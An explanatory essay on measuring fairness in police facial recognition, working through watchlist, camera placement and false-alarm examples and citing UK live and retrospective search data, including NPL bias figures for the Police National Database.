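Howard and colleagues suggest choosing algorithms by accuracy and fairness together. Using Pareto optimization, a buyer first discards any algorithm if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other, then chooses among the rest. This helps only if the fairness measure is sensible. With the Gini coefficient, all three models in the table would remain, including Qwen2-VL-2B, because each is either more accurate or more equal than each of the others. Only FaceLLM-8B would remain if fairness were measured by the absolute difference.

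No single summary is therefore safe to use alone. A buyer should first check each group's FMR and FNMR at the threshold the system will use, along with the number of errors behind each rate. The buyer should then reject any recognizer whose error rates are unacceptably high for even one group. For the remaining recognizers, a ratio or Gini coefficient shows gaps in false matches better than the FDR does, because realistic FMRs are too small to affect the FDR much.

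## Why unequal match rates can still matter on watchlists and in police searches

A buyer can use each group's false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) to judge how well a recognizer distinguishes people, but not to learn whose photographs the police will put in the gallery or where the cameras will stand. Those decisions can be unfair even if the recognizer never errs, which is the best reason to compare match rates between groups.

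### An unfair list and a perfect recognizer

Suppose 5,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera, and a system compares every face with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are looking for. The list includes 30 of the passers-by from group A and 10 from group B. A perfect system flags those 40 people and nobody else, so its match rate is 0.6% for group A and 0.2% for group B. Demographic parity requires equal numbers of alerts here, which the system can reach only by making mistakes:

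| Alerts in each group | Listed people missed | Unlisted people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 in group A | none |
| 20 | 10 in group A | 10 in group B |
| 30 | none | 20 in group B |

Each option involves 20 mistakes, the fewest that parity allows.

Whether a passer-by is on the list is a fact, but it depends on an officer's decision to put them there. Suppose 40 passers-by in each group meet the official criteria for listing, but officers have listed 30 of them from group A and only 10 from group B, perhaps because they investigate group A more. Suppose also that the recognizer makes no errors. Someone in group A who meets the criteria is then three times as likely to set off an alert as someone in group B who meets them. Equalized odds holds because the error rates are zero in both groups, so checking it would not reveal this disparity, but comparing match rates would. The problem resembles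 that of arrest records that misrepresent crime, except that the recognizer's own label is correct and the doubt is about the decision to list.

The gap would look the same if only 30 people in group A and 10 in the other group met the criteria and officers had listed them all. It would also look the same if 20 of the 30 people in group A should not have been on the list. In that case, the police should remove those 20. Imposing parity on the recognizer would be a poor substitute. If it suppressed 20 of group A's alerts at random, the match rates would be equal, but on average six or seven of the remaining 10 alerts would be for people who should not have been on the list.

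The police also decide where to put the camera, and match rates may not show the effect of that choice. Suppose they move it to a street where 8,000 of every 10,000 passers-by belong to group A, and the list includes the same share of each group's passers-by as before. A perfect system now flags 48 people from group A and 4 from group B, so group A gets 12 times as many alerts as group B, up from three times. The match rates are still 0.6% and 0.2%, because they count alerts per passer-by. Counting alerts per resident shows the effect. If 50,000 people from each group live in the town, the move raises group A's alerts from 0.6 to 0.96 per thousand residents and lowers group B's from 0.2 to 0.08.

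Operators can change a watchlist quickly. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a British government table about deployments at the ferry port of Holyhead, gives a watchlist size of 1,942 for 10–12 November and 4,867 for 27 November. The threshold was 0.64 both times. The system scanned 2,038 faces on 10–12 November and produced no alerts. In two sessions on 27 November, it scanned 1,533 faces and produced one alert, which was correct. The table does not include ethnicity, so nobody can use it to compare groups.

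### False alarms for people who are not on the list

Equal FMRs don't protect individuals equally either. Suppose a watchlist has 8,000 entries from group A and 2,000 from group B. The FMR is one in a million within each group, and the recognizer almost never confuses people from different groups. The system compares each passer-by with all 10,000 entries, but only the entries from the passer-by's own group create a real risk of a false match. Each group's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then

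group A: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^8,000 ≈ 0.8%

group B: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000 ≈ 0.2%

An innocent member of group A faces four times the risk of a false match, because the list has four times as many people the recognizer might confuse them with.

Combining this list with the earlier 5,000 passers-by from each group, and assuming that the system recognizes everyone who is on the list, gives the following results:

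| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Unlisted people flagged | about 40 | about 10 |
| Match rate | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Alerts that are right | 43% | 50% |

Group A gets about 50 more alerts than group B. About 30 of the extra alerts are false alarms, and the other 20 result from who is on the list. A better recognizer could remove the false alarms, but group A would still get three times as many alerts as group B.

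The fourfold risk depends on the assumption that the recognizer never confuses people from different groups. If it confused them a tenth as often as people from the same group, the false alarm rates would be 0.82% and 0.28%, about a threefold difference. Now suppose a recognizer had no broad homogeneity (the tendency to confuse people of the same sex and race) but had the same average FMR over all the comparisons in the example. Both groups would then have a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which is lower than before for group A and higher for group B.

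A shorter list reduces false alarms for everyone. Removing entries that don't meet the criteria doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas a stricter threshold makes the system miss more of the people on the list. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested one live system with lists of up to 180,000 entries. If all the entries on a list of that length came from one group and the FMR were again one in a million, about 16% of that group's innocent passers-by would set off an alert.

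### What live deployments report

Police forces report far fewer false alarms than in these invented examples. London's Metropolitan Police said that a pilot in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, reports that a five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts, about one per 153,000 faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

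The same system's error rate can look very different depending on the denominator. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2024–25 produced 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were true. About one alert in 208 was therefore false. An officer can use this rate to judge how far to trust an alert. For someone walking past the camera, the more relevant rate is false alerts per face scanned, which is always much lower because most people set off no alert.

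A comparison between groups needs both rates for each group, and ten false alerts are very few to divide. If one group supplied a fifth of the faces and the system treated everyone alike, that group would still get four or more of the ten false alerts about 12% of the time. Small counts don't show that a system is fair, either. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is Britain's data protection regulator.)

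### Searching 19 million custody photographs

British police also search for suspects after a crime, using images from security cameras, phones or social media. They call this retrospective facial recognition. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test by NPL. At an FMR of one in a million, each search would produce about 19 false matches if every photograph carried the same risk.

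The gallery includes many people who were never charged with a crime, Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. Police inspectors later found that forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. When a search correctly finds someone through such a photograph, the recognizer has made no error, but the police had no right to keep the picture. The photograph also raises the risk of a false match for people who look similar.

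The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the database's search algorithm, made by the company Cognitec. At the setting that police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. False positives were much less even. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these rates from the evaluation:

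| Person searched for | FPIR |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

About one in ten searches for Black women who weren't in the gallery returned someone else. This isn't the share of Black women who have been false suspects, or the share of all matches for Black women that are wrong. The rate for Black women was also 25 times the rate for Black men, which the combined figure for Black people doesn't show.

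The rates also depend on the threshold. According to a description quoted in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the figures came from tests at "a lower setting". The 9.9% figure therefore doesn't apply to stricter settings.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pushed to keep a match threshold with known bias because a more accurate one produced fewer suspects. According to Briefly's summary of the story, published under the same title, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, declined to say which threshold police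 used after the reversal.

The fall from 56% to 14% may not mean a large loss of useful leads, because a potential match may be the wrong person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, which covers Police Scotland, found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. Judging the higher threshold requires knowing how many of the lost results were correct, since the number of results alone doesn't help in setting a threshold or judging fairness.

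The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. According to the government's summary, the Home Office has bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. But in November 2026, the inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

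### What officers do with a match

The government's defence of the system relies heavily on human checks. The summary says that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at a potential match, and that investigators must always seek corroborating evidence. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined whether this happens. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspection's findings that UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

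As Bot Mutiny recounts, the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a result was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings make the NPL's false positive rates more worrying, because people don't always carry out the checks that should catch false matches.

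Even a careful visual check may fail to catch a false match, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a search flagged him. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* quotes the force's admission that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. But if the search was biased, the officers were assessing a match which that bias had helped produce.

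Evidence from outside the image is a better safeguard. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition in an investigation. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes Williams as saying that he is 6 feet 2 and the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. If so, checking his height should have ruled him out. The two arrests show how a false match can harm someone, but not how often such mistakes happen in any group.

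Comparing match rates is pointless when every search returns a fixed number of candidates, because the match rate is then 100% in every group. NIST recommends measuring such searches by how highly they rank the right person. An auditor worried about innocent people should also look at which candidates the police investigated.

### Choosing whom to scan

Sometimes an officer chooses whom to scan. In South Wales, police photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the image with custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of a Guardian story, gives figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the area's population.

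Relative to their share of the population, people from ethnic minorities were about 4.2 times as likely as white people to be scanned. They made up 11% of people arrested, and relative to arrests the ratio is about 2.6. Arrests may be the fairer benchmark if they reflect who commits crimes, but if officers arrest minorities too readily, using arrests understates the disparity. The gap is too large to be chance on either benchmark. About 65 of the 271 people scanned (24%) were from ethnic minorities, compared with the 30 or so expected from their share of arrests. The force said that the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

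A perfect recognizer would not close this gap, because it arises before the software compares any faces. Match rates could help explain it, though not in the way that demographic parity suggests. Suppose half the white people whom officers scan match a photograph on file, but only 30% of the minority people do. The minority has the lower match rate, yet it may be the group with reason to complain, because officers seem to be scanning its members on weaker grounds. With a street camera, by contrast, people would worry for the group with the higher match rate.

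Even this test can mislead, because members of a minority will match more often if police have photographed a larger share of them in custody. The higher match rate could make the officers' choices look better justified than they were.

### Whether to judge the list or the output

Critics of police face recognition argue that accuracy doesn't settle whether it is fair. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). The watchlist example supports at least part of this view, because if a list unfairly targets one group, a more accurate recognizer will find more of the people who shouldn't be on it.

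One can answer that a watchlist should be judged by its rules for listing people, not by the recognizer's output. If the rule allows only people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes, an entry is justified only if the person has such a warrant. A police force that aimed for equal match rates would have to leave off some people with warrants or add some without them. A listed person can also challenge an entry that breaks the rule, but can't get off the list by citing their group's match rate.

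This answer is right about the remedy, but it doesn't justify ignoring match rates. In the example where 40 people in each group met the criteria and officers listed 30 from one group and 10 from the other, every entry would pass a check against the rule. The unfairness is that officers left off more eligible people from one group, which nobody can discover by checking the entries one at a time. Comparing the groups can at least show that there may be a problem.

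Police also need adequate rules for using face recognition. The inspectors concluded that Britain has no comprehensive statutory framework for this, which makes it harder for forces to know the lawful basis for a search. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 4 November 2026), the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

Some critics object to mass surveillance as such, and match rates have little to do with that objection. If the police put everyone in the country on a watchlist and tracked them all without error, every group would have a match rate of 100%, so demographic parity would hold.

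### Reading a gap in match rates

An auditor can calculate match rates without knowing whether any match was correct. That makes them useful when the police won't disclose the list or nobody has checked the results. But many combinations of causes produce the same match rate. If s is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery, and the system finds a share t of them, then

match rate = s × t + (1 − s) × FPIR

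This leaves out the rare searches that miss the right person but return somebody else. The next table applies the formula to three invented sets of searches. The first two use the NPL's false positive rates for white people and Black women. The third uses the lower of those two rates but has more people in the gallery.

| | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for people in the gallery (s) | 50% | 50% | 55% |
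| Share of those people found (t) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| FPIR | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.04% |
| Match rate | 49.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Matches that are wrong | 0.04% | 9.1% | 0.03% |

The second and third sets have the same match rate, 5 points above the first. But one match in 11 is wrong in the second set, compared with about one in 3,000 in the third. The second set needs a better algorithm or a stricter threshold. In the third, the auditor should ask why more of the people are in the gallery, which may have an innocent explanation. The 5-point gap also greatly understates the problem in the second set, where the false positive rate is nearly 250 times as high as in the first.

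Equal match rates are also poor evidence of how well a recognizer works for each group. If the recognizer in the first watchlist example missed 20 of the 30 listed people from group A and found all 10 from group B, parity would hold. The misses would offset group A's larger share of the list, and improving recognition of group A would bring the gap back.

The counts also have to be large enough. If two groups of equal size had the same chance of an alert, 40 alerts would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about once in 450 times, while four alerts would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly five times out of eight. A threefold gap is therefore worth investigating on its own when there are 40 alerts, but not when there are four.

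When a gap is large enough to matter, an auditor should first separate correct matches from false ones. False matches may come from the algorithm, the threshold, the photographs or the number of similar people in the gallery. For correct matches, the auditor needs the reason for each entry on the list and some record of people who met the criteria but whom officers didn't list. The auditor should check the effect of location separately, through a comparison with the people who live nearby. All of this depends on police records, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says the police aren't logging their use of retrospective searches. Without a log of the searches that found nothing, an auditor can't calculate the match rate.
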